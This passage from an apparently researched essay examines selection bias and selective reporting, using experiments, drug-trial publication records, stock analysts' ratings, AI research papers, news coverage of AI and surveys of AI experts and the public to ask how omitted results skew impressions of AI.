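Participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, the source added numbers from the other side to bring the total to three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

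In one round the first number was 150, so the natural guess was "above 100". The source then showed 110, 150 and 110 and kept back two numbers. Anyone who remembered the rule could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100. They had to be 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 the best estimate for each. The calculation is then:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A participant who forgot the hidden numbers and averaged the four visible ones would say 130. The average answer was 119.

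A control group played the same rounds but also saw a 70 for each hidden number below 100 and a 130 for each one above it. The main group could have worked out these values and lacked only the display, yet the control group's average answer was 110.

The error could also favour low numbers. In a round that began with a 50, the source showed mostly low numbers, and the main group's average answer was about 91 when the best estimate was about 97. Enke's source works like a social media feed that tracks a user's views and shows more content that matches them. Someone whose first experience of an AI tool was bad would get a feed full of AI blunders and end up too pessimistic, for the same reason that others end up too optimistic.

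Few participants made about half of the necessary correction, although the average answer of 119 might suggest that this was typical. Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means averaging only the visible numbers. Across the main version and two variants, 53% of participants used one method consistently enough for Enke to identify it, and 87% of these scored exactly 0 or 1. The other participants varied from round to round but also neglected the hidden numbers, with a median score of 0.40.

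This split suggests that people either think of the hidden numbers or don't. Enke tested this against the alternative that people think of them but find the correction too difficult.

In one test, the source picked the visible numbers at random, so there was no slant to correct. Participants saw four of eight numbers and only had to remember that hidden numbers average 100. They neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before. Another test made the visible numbers harder to average while leaving the hidden ones just as easy to infer, and participants neglected the hidden numbers more. The arithmetic seems to have left them less attention for the hidden numbers.

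In the most practical test, Enke added a single hint, on the screen and at the end of the instructions, to pay attention to the numbers that the source did not show. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Enke estimates that the hint removed about half of the effect. The hint can't have taught participants much, because nearly 80% of those in the earlier versions could already give the correct average for numbers above or below 100 when asked directly.

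Experience helped participants less than the hint did. Those who learned the right answer after each of several practice rounds did no better in later rounds. A reader disappointed by an overpraised AI tool may therefore conclude that the tool was bad without asking how the praise reached them.

### Learning from people who chose to take part

Selection neglect means treating what one sees as a fair sample of everything there is. It can mislead people even when nobody hides a failure. In *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023), participants decided whether to invest in projects after seeing how earlier projects had turned out. The record covered only projects that somebody had invested in, because the others never went ahead.

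In the underlying model, each project depends on three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they add up to at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice. Suppose all the earlier investors saw the first die and invested only when it showed 8 or more. A new investor sees the second die, which shows 5. Only 10% of all projects with a 5 on that die succeed. In the record of funded projects, however, 30% of those with a 5 succeeded, because the earlier investors had screened out projects with a poor first die. A new investor who trusts the record will think the project is three times as likely to succeed as it is.

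The problem gets worse when the earlier investors are choosier. If they had invested only when the first die showed 10, the recorded success rate for projects with a 5 on the second die would be 40%.

Barron and colleagues told participants exactly how projects succeed or fail, so participants could have corrected for the selection. They still relied heavily on the record and were too optimistic. As the model predicts, the bias grew when the researchers replaced one in three human players with a computer player that didn't make this mistake. The bias disappeared when new investors could recognise the features that had attracted earlier investors. In a follow-up experiment, an overwhelming majority of participants were at least partly naive about the selection.

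Companies that publish accounts of their success with AI are like the earlier investors, in that they tried AI on tasks that looked suitable to them. Even if these accounts are complete and honest, another company that reads them may expect similar results on a task that the first companies would have rejected. The better the first companies are at choosing tasks, the more their success rate will overstate what the next company can expect, unless that company can judge its own tasks in the same way.

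Expertise may not protect people from this mistake. Barron and colleagues cite Koehler and Mercer's 2009 work on investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. Both professional and novice investors failed to allow for the selection. A demonstration reel of an AI product's best results is similar advertising, but it is an open question whether AI professionals are more wary of such reels than professional investors are of fund advertisements.

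### Listeners who expect a sales pitch

People do better when they think of the speaker as somebody trying to win. The speaker's motive is obvious in the Stick Contest, the experiment in which Barnett and colleagues showed that weak evidence can backfire. There are five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants a judge to believe that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wants the judge to believe it is less. Both contestants can see all five sticks, but each may reveal only one.

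The 723 participants first took the contestants' place. They looked at sticks of two, four, seven, eight and nine inches and said which one each contestant would show. About 67% expected the strongest evidence, such as the nine-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long", and the rest expected something weaker. Then all the participants became judges of a new set of sticks and saw one stick from the first contestant.

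Some judges saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long". Taken alone, the stick slightly favours that contestant, but a contestant with a longer one would surely have shown it. The other four sticks are therefore probably no longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five. Judges answered on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. After weak evidence, those who had expected the contestant to show the strongest stick gave an average answer of 34.7. Those who had expected something weaker gave an average of 50.1, which means the stick did not change their opinion.

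Even the wary judges were only slightly wary. Suppose every whole number of inches from one to nine is equally likely for each stick and the contestant always shows the longest. If that stick is six inches long, the chance that the average is above five inches is less than 3%. The judges' answer of about 35 was far higher, although some may have doubted that the contestant would always show the longest stick.

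Barnett and colleagues measured what judges expected of the speaker but did not assign those expectations, so the judges who expected weaker evidence might have differed in some other way, such as by paying less attention. However, the researchers screened for inattention, and many of these judges gave sensible reasons for their answers, for example that a speaker might hold back the strongest stick to look impartial. A cautious advocate of AI may likewise lead with a moderate success, and a listener who took that for the best available would be too pessimistic.

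Every participant had played the contestants before acting as a judge, so they had just thought about what a partisan would choose to show. This may have worked like the hint in Enke's experiment. Barnett and colleagues say they were not trying to show that people reason this way spontaneously. The 67% is therefore weak evidence of how many people, on seeing an enthusiast's post about a new model, would ask whether it showed the best result the enthusiast had.

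### From laboratory tasks to AI commentary

Readers of AI commentary have a harder problem than these participants. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and which kind the source would hide, and the judges in the Stick Contest knew that there were five sticks and what each contestant wanted. Readers seldom know this much about a commentator, so remembering that some results are hidden is only a first step for them. Enke also expects the correction to be much harder outside the laboratory.

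Readers can also do things the experiments didn't allow, such as trying the system themselves, looking for critics, or checking how a commentator's earlier praise has held up. The experiments show that people can neglect selection even when they have all the information they need. They don't show how wrong the public is about AI after hearing from many sources over several years, so a score of 0.5 on Enke's scale is not an estimate of that error.

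The studies of speakers have a different limit. Researchers can inspect an essay writer's notes to see what the writer found and then dropped, but outsiders can't see a commentator's unsuccessful tests. The nearest substitute is to change the instructions, as Wolfe and Britt did. An interviewer could run a rough version of their experiment by asking an AI enthusiast to describe the three worst failures of the past month. A quick, detailed answer would mean that the enthusiast had noticed the failures and chosen not to post them. If the enthusiast named none, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have seen no failures, failed to register them, or preferred not to say.

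## Counts of what is left out in research papers, news reports and analysts' advice

Outsiders can seldom see the tests that an AI commentator ran but didn't report, but they can sometimes find unpublished drug trials. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not the drug worked. Researchers can then count the trials that appear in the FDA's reviews but not in medical journals.

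### Antidepressant trials

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compares the FDA's judgements of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, and they published 11 in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made the outcome look positive.

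| FDA's judgement | Trials | Not published | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| All | 74 | 23 | 48 | 3 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were reported as positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive. About half of this gap comes from leaving out the unpublished trials, since the FDA judged 73% of the published ones positive. The rest comes from 11 trials that were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the published trials than in the full set.

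The researchers couldn't tell whether authors and sponsors had never submitted the missing trials or editors and reviewers had rejected them.

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive, and seven of the 15 negative trials as negative (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The other eight went unpublished or appeared in articles that conflicted with the FDA's report. An article can conflict with that report even if all its numbers are correct, for example by opening with a statistically significant result when the trial's main result was not significant.

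Rules on registering trials and reporting their results took effect between the two groups of drugs, and they may explain the improvement. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial is probably harder to leave unpublished.

The average also hides how bad the problem still was for vilazodone, a drug approved in 2011. Companies ran seven trials of it, and journals published the two positive trials but none of the five negative ones, so a reader of the journals would have seen only positive results.

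Even so, the newer antidepressants did beat placebo in the FDA's own data. Their average benefit there was 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients ordinarily vary), compared with 0.29 in the journals, so selective publication exaggerated a real effect.

Nobody has a similar list of all the tests that AI developers and commentators have run, so the antidepressant figures can't show how much to discount favourable reports about AI. They do show that 94% of published results can be favourable when about half of all results are, even in a field with professional referees.

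### Analysts who rate what they like

Brokerage firms employ analysts to rate companies' shares, usually on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Like AI commentators, these analysts can largely choose what to write about. In 1997 the accounting researchers Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien published a study of how they choose. It included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms who reported on 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). The analysts tended to start covering a share when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable.

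Leaving out some ratings can skew the published ones even if every rating is sincere. Suppose an analyst studies 100 companies and thinks 30 are worth buying, 40 worth holding and 30 worth selling. The analyst publishes all the "buy" ratings, half of the "hold" ratings and three of the "sell" ratings. Clients see 53 ratings, of which 57% are "buy" and 6% are "sell", although the analyst thinks as many companies are worth selling as buying.

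Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, reuse McNichols and O'Brien's data from 1987 to 1994 and report the full distribution of ratings. Their table compares analysts' first ratings of newly covered shares with their ratings of shares they already covered. It also compares ratings of shares that analysts kept covering with the last ratings of shares they then dropped.

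| Rating | Newly covered | Already covered | Later kept | Later dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 44% | 24% | 31% | 23% |
| Buy | 25% | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| Hold | 29% | 41% | 35% | 50% |
| Sell or strong sell | 2% | 10% | 8% | 11% |

Analysts were about to drop the shares in the last column, yet only 11% of their final ratings were recommendations to sell. They usually stopped writing about a share without ever having published a clearly negative opinion of it.

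Analysts were also slower to report bad news, with a median gap of 127 days between downgrades and 98 days between upgrades. McNichols suggested that some analysts wait to see whether the next piece of information will be better, or wait for someone else to announce the bad news first.

Some of the favourable ratings were deserved. In the first financial year that ended after the rating, the median return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment) was 14.0% for newly covered companies and 12.9% for those already covered. It was lower for companies analysts dropped, and lower still for companies none of the sampled analysts covered. McNichols and O'Brien also found no evidence that analysts inflated their first ratings to please management.

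How much this kind of selection misleads readers therefore depends on what they want to know. A client who wants an opinion of one newly rated company can mostly trust the rating. But a client who averages all the published ratings to judge the stock market will be too optimistic, because the companies that analysts thought poorly of are mostly missing. Similarly, someone who writes only about AI tools they like may describe each one accurately but still mislead readers about AI tools in general.

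Sun and Liu compared companies that analysts stopped covering with companies with the same rating that they kept covering. The dropped companies later had lower earnings, except among those rated "strong sell", where analysts had already given clients their most negative view. The evidence from share prices was mixed. An AI commentator who stops mentioning a tool they used to recommend may likewise have come to think less of it, but AI tools go out of date so quickly that the commentator may have moved on to a newer one.

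McNichols's explanations for the pattern don't require dishonesty either. Analysts build a reputation by picking winners. Any investor might act on advice to buy a share, but advice to sell it is useful mainly to those who already own it. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with companies' managers, who are potential clients of the analysts' firms and an important source of information. The pattern lasted well beyond the study period. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* reports that only 4% of recommendations from 1995 to 2001 were rated "underperform" or "sell".

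### Harms and limitations in AI papers

AI research has no list of unpublished experiments to compare with the journals, so researchers have counted what authors leave out of the papers they publish. In one such count, described in *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 98 contained no mention of harm that the work might do.

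An author can be frank about how often a system fails while ignoring what it might do to people when it succeeds, so this figure does not measure hype. Some of the 98 papers may also have had no particular harm to discuss. A faster method for a standard calculation, for example, can contribute to almost any use of AI, good or bad. An author who proposes a method for recognising faces has much less excuse for not discussing harm. The 98 include both kinds of paper, so the total is an upper limit on the number of real omissions.

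The papers also date from a time when hardly anyone expected such a discussion. NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020, after the last of these papers had appeared. Since nearly all papers left the discussion out, readers can infer very little about any one paper from its absence.

Limitations, the weaknesses in research that might affect its findings, bear more directly on what AI can do. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) called the disclosure of limitations "uncommon" in machine learning, even though NeurIPS had added a checklist in 2021 that encouraged it. Through interviews and a survey with 30 researchers in and around the field, they developed exercises to help authors find and describe the limitations of their own work.

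Smith and colleagues saw evidence that these researchers perceived a stigma around admitting limitations. Earlier work in other fields linked that stigma to the fear that reviewers will reject a candid paper. Medical researchers, for example, believe that beyond a certain level of openness their chances of acceptance start to fall, perhaps to zero. Researchers who think this way leave limitations out deliberately, as the essay writers did with the other side's arguments.

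Besides fear, Smith and colleagues point to a lack of guidance and training, so some authors may not recognise a limitation when they have one. Conferences prefer positive results, and researchers seldom discuss failures openly. The field also values methods that work in many settings, which may tempt authors to claim more than they have tested. These explanations come from earlier publications. The evidence of stigma comes from only 30 people, most of whom Smith and colleagues recruited through social media. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of limitations may be more interested in the subject than other researchers are.

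Limitations sections soon became almost universal at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in natural-language processing (AI research on text and speech), after the conferences made them compulsory from late 2022. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) checked the 15,944 papers that the conferences accepted from then until the end of 2025. Only 95 lacked the section. In 50 of those, the authors discussed limitations elsewhere in the paper, which leaves 45, or 0.3%, with no such discussion. None of the 3,214 papers at EMNLP in 2025 broke the rule.

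Limitations sections were rare before ACL and EMNLP required them. Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025, and their figures imply that fewer than 300 came from the five ACL and EMNLP conferences held before the requirement. Researchers can hardly have become so much more aware of their work's weaknesses within a year or two, so many earlier authors must have left out limitations they could have described.

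Every experiment has limits, if only because the researchers tried a finite number of systems on a finite number of tasks. An experimental paper that mentions no limitations has therefore left something out, though it may be trivial. The objection that some papers have no harms worth discussing doesn't apply to limitations.

When a limitations section is compulsory, its presence no longer distinguishes a candid author from an evasive one, so readers have to look at what is in it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on three common ways of writing such sections. Some authors ask reviewers to forgive the flaws, some admit the limitations only to dismiss them, and some explain how the uncertainty affects their findings. Only the last helps a reader much. When Thaeprasit and colleagues categorised the contents of limitations sections, they needed seven categories for material that isn't a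 limitation, such as plans for future work and the strengths of the method.

Researchers can use peer reviews to check whether authors have left out something important. *BAGELS* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training and testing software that extracts limitations from papers, warns that authors may underreport their limitations or hedge them carefully. The dataset includes reviewers' comments on 2,802 NeurIPS papers, so a researcher can compare the weaknesses that authors admit with those that reviewers found. If a reviewer raises a serious problem that the authors never mention, the paper left out a real weakness, unless the reviewer was mistaken. This is the closest equivalent in AI research to the comparison with the FDA's files, but it is weaker because reviewers see only what the authors submit and can't detect a failed experiment that was left out of the paper.

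### Who speaks in the news, and how favourably

Most people never read a research paper on AI and rely on journalists to choose the facts and who comments on them. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, and neither dominated in the rest.

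The balance varied sharply depending on who was speaking. The researchers classed a source as invested if that person had a stake in the AI product being discussed. This included university researchers describing systems they were developing.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
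| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Favourable coverage may use more invested sources because of the subjects it covers. A journalist writing about a new product will naturally call its developers, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will naturally call a lawyer. The figures would then differ even if the sources did nothing to make the coverage favourable.

Costs dominated in some articles that quoted only invested people, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. This happened in 38% of such articles in the *New York Times*, but in only 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Wall Street Journal* was also the most favourable overall, with benefits dominant in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in the *New York Times* and 29% in the *Washington Post*.

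These newspapers did not generally leave out AI's weaknesses. Journalists mentioned its shortcomings in 53% of the articles and described it as working well in 57%. Vicsek and colleagues also found more language of disappointment than of hype. The hype often took up only a sentence or two and was linked to people from the industry.

Several articles told readers to lower their expectations of AI, and some described its progress as a series of small steps. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few months after the last of these articles, and AI has since advanced much faster than they suggested it would. By this rough check, the doubters were less accurate about the speed of progress than the people they were correcting. Later progress doesn't refute their other complaints, such as those about surveillance and bias, because these don't depend on how fast AI improves.

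Research on other newspapers and periods has had mixed results. In 2018, a Reuters Institute study of British media found that people from business were among the most quoted sources on AI, and that articles quoting them tended to be more positive. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a later review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which found their coverage more critical than previous accounts had assumed.

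In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) classified 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. In the trade press, 54% were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in the national news media. They found no negative articles in local papers.

The three researchers judged only headlines and subheadings, so criticism further down an article didn't count. Tone was also hard to judge. In a first trial with a five-point scale, all three agreed on only a quarter of the articles, so they switched to three categories.

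A headline can be negative without criticizing AI. One of the researchers' examples of a negative article is headlined "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which is bad news only because the technology is supposed to be so useful that companies lose money without it. Predictions of mass unemployment are also negative, but they assume that AI can do the jobs. This matters for most research on AI news, because much of the coverage is about AI's effects rather than its abilities. In *Framing Generative AI*, for instance, Lee and Park (2026) found that societal and economic impacts were the most frequent subjects when the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Anyone who wants to know whether journalists overstate what AI can do would have to count claims about its abilities separately from the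 overall tone.

Vestergaard and colleagues cite an estimate from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, that 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025. Most therefore did not, but only 27 of the 498 Danish articles, about 5%, were mainly about companies that used little or no AI. A reader could easily overestimate how common AI was in Danish business.

That gap is evidence of selection, but not of suppressed criticism. A company that carries on as before isn't usually news, and it may never have tried AI or may have no complaint about it. Missing stories about companies that tried AI and gave it up would matter more, but the count doesn't show how many such companies there were.

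### Commentators, payments and early access

All these counts are of articles, papers or ratings, and none tracks what individual AI commentators praise and pass over across time. Averages can't show whether particular writers are consistently favourable. Suppose ten writers each publish ten articles about AI, and half of the 100 articles are favourable. Each writer might have written five favourable articles and five unfavourable ones, or five writers might have praised everything while the other five condemned everything. Only in the second case are any of the writers enthusiasts. McNichols and O'Brien could study analysts' habits because their database recorded which analyst issued each rating and when. Without similar records for newsletters, podcasts and social media accounts, the claim that AI enthusiasts consistently leave out criticism is plausible but unmeasured.

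The same is true of the influence of payments and early access. The caveats in the early praise for GPT-5 show that early access doesn't prevent all criticism. To find out whether it prevents some criticism, a researcher would need to know who received access, how many of them published nothing, and whether those who criticised one model were given early access to the next.

An analyst who offends a company's managers risks losing a source of information, and a commentator who depends on a developer for early access runs much the same risk. The relationship can matter even if neither is paid. Vicsek and colleagues come closest to measuring such ties in AI, but their category of invested people combines those who would profit from a product with those who are only attached to their own work. The difference between 71% and 12% therefore can't show how much of the slant could be due to money.

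Finance has tried disclosure as a remedy. Stock-market rules introduced in 2002 required analysts to state at the end of each report what ratings they had given the share over the past year. According to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, analysts still tended towards optimism afterwards.

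## Surveys of AI experts: who becomes one, who answers and how groups differ

Stock analysts can choose not to write about companies they think poorly of, and AI researchers can keep unpopular opinions private. A survey team can avoid this problem by listing people who know about AI and asking them all the same questions. The answers don't depend on who enjoys speaking in public or which remarks the press picks up. The team can also ask about failures and harms as well as successes, which makes selective omission harder.

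A survey of AI experts doesn't correct for selection into the field, since it can only reach people who became AI experts. Its results can also have non-response bias, because most people who receive a questionnaire ignore it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Who becomes an expert

AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to become AI experts. This argument assumes that forecasts depend partly on traits unrelated to knowledge of AI, such as temperament. It therefore applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement, because temperament has less influence on explicit calculations that others can check.

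Suppose 900 students all know the same facts about AI. A third of them expect human-level AI in 2040, a third in 2060 and a third in 2080. If 30% of the first group, 20% of the second and 10% of the third go into AI research, the 180 researchers will expect it in about 2053 on average, and the other 720 people in about 2062. The average for all 900 is 2060, so the researchers' average is nearly seven years earlier than the whole group's, and the others' average is less than two years later. AI Impacts similarly argues that most of the bias should lie in the smaller, selected group.

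To estimate the real gap, AI Impacts sorted the people in the MIRI dataset by occupation and worked out when each seemed to think human-level AI would become more likely than not. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 13 | 2033 |
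| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts treats these gaps as upper limits on the bias, but they are very rough. The samples are small, and the predictions span at least 12 years, during which AI changed. The gaps also combine selection into the field with selection into making public predictions, because everyone in the dataset had made one.

A more serious weakness is that insiders may know more. If learning what researchers know would move anyone's forecast from 2062 to 2053, the same gap would appear among the 900 students without any selection. The futurists are some evidence against this explanation, because they gave dates as early as the researchers in general AI did, presumably without the same technical knowledge. But AI Impacts also mentions a Future of Humanity Institute survey in which computer scientists and other academics had similar views,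 whereas strong selection would make their views differ. A better test would be to ask students for their forecasts before they choose a specialism and again some years later.

### Who answers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 such authors. Roughly 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The survey is still useful, though its forecasts are out of date, because the researchers tested carefully for non-response bias.

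The researchers first tried to make the survey attractive to people with no special interest in its subject. In a pilot, they offered 5% of the authors $50 and another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50. The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could follow links to earlier surveys and see what kind of question to expect.

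Afterwards, the survey team looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Differences like these bias a result only if the missing people would have answered differently. Most of the traits had no statistically significant association with when respondents thought AI would outperform people at everything or how they thought that would turn out. For example, the median respondent in industry gave "extremely good" long-run outcomes a probability of about 13%, compared with 10% in academia, and both groups gave "extremely bad" outcomes 5%. Adding the missing industry researchers would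 therefore have changed little. Region mattered more, because researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform people 11 years sooner than the rest did. Since people in Asia responded less often, the survey's overall date was probably slightly later than it would have been if everyone had responded.

These checks can miss some bias, because two professors with the same employer, country and citation count can still disagree about AI, and the more interested one may be more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues point out that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive, so people obsessed with the question can't have dominated the sample. A milder bias is still possible. For example, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but if people with that view were one and a half times as likely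 to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be 59%.

The survey also provides a weak test of whether inside knowledge explains experts' early dates. If it did, one might expect researchers with longer careers to give earlier dates than newcomers. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field, but each group they compared had 36 to 65 people, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

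### What the critics said

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from researchers invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions because many seemed written from the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not all AI researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, objecting that the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

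Dietterich's refusal shows that a vague invitation can't fully prevent people from selecting themselves by opinion, since they can still leave once they see the questions. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, answered no questions. Some may have shared Dietterich's objection, and others may just have been busy.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people would be underrepresented, and the citation figures support this. The effect on the answers seems to have been small. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more, but only 48% of those who had worked in their field for at least 20 years did so.

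Mitchell also objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect this problem, because the people left out were never invited. The same is true of engineers who build AI systems but don't publish.

The critics also noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI risk. Katja Grace replied that it was important to know whether most researchers shared this concern, and pointed to an essay Grace had written setting out the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

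These critics were concerned about a bias towards alarm, but people who are alarmed by AI, like people who are enthusiastic about it, tend to expect it to become very capable. If the survey attracted worried people, it may have overstated how soon researchers expected powerful AI.

Question wording made a bigger difference than any trait in the non-response tests. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. They asked the other half how likely machines were to do so within 10, 20 or 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Because the split was random, the difference can't be due to who responded.

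Asking about jobs instead of tasks mattered even more. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so we would expect similar dates. Because the dates are so far apart, enthusiasts and sceptics can both quote the same survey accurately to support their views.

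### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are a useful comparison group because they are informed about AI but did not choose it as a career. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, superforecasters, experts and members of the public regularly answer the same questions. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May.

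In one question, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel had answered the same question in summer 2025, and the averages in the first two rows come from people who answered both times.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
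|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level of impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Same question, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
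| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Comparing these experts with superforecasters suggests that selection into the field accounts for little of what the experts now expect of AI. If the experts had high expectations mainly because optimists become experts, superforecasters should expect clearly less. Superforecasters did expect less impact in 2025, but by spring 2026 they had closed more than half of the gap, and they gave an earlier date than the experts for the software tasks. They were also more likely than the experts to think AI would be good for the country.

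Comparing experts with superforecasters is an imperfect test of expert bias. Superforecasters may defer to experts and so inherit any bias the experts have. They may also have become more optimistic because they saw the same announcements and press coverage as everyone else. And superforecasters who agree to answer questions about AI month after month may be more interested in it than most.

The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happened, that it was equally likely to come before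 or after 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Leaving out the 80% makes these forecasts sound more confident than they are. If there is an 80% chance that it comes this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, then the chance that it comes by 2050 is only about 40%. The dates also can't be compared directly with the 2047 in Grace and colleagues' survey, because that survey covered physical tasks as well and did not depend on a panel's agreement.

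About two thirds of the experts thought AI would damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among the public. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described surveys in which the gap between AI insiders' optimism and the public's unease was "night and day". The panel's answers suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

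### Inside an AI company

The gap is wider when the insiders work for an AI developer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with US adults. It found that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

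Yet the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The staff did not seem to be exaggerating AI's present abilities, at least by the public's standards. The study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026.

The groups did differ about how useful AI was. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. The groups largely agreed about what AI could do, which is the easiest of these questions to check. They disagreed about how much time it saved, and disagreed even more about what it would soon achieve.

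When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed more to this difference than anything else.

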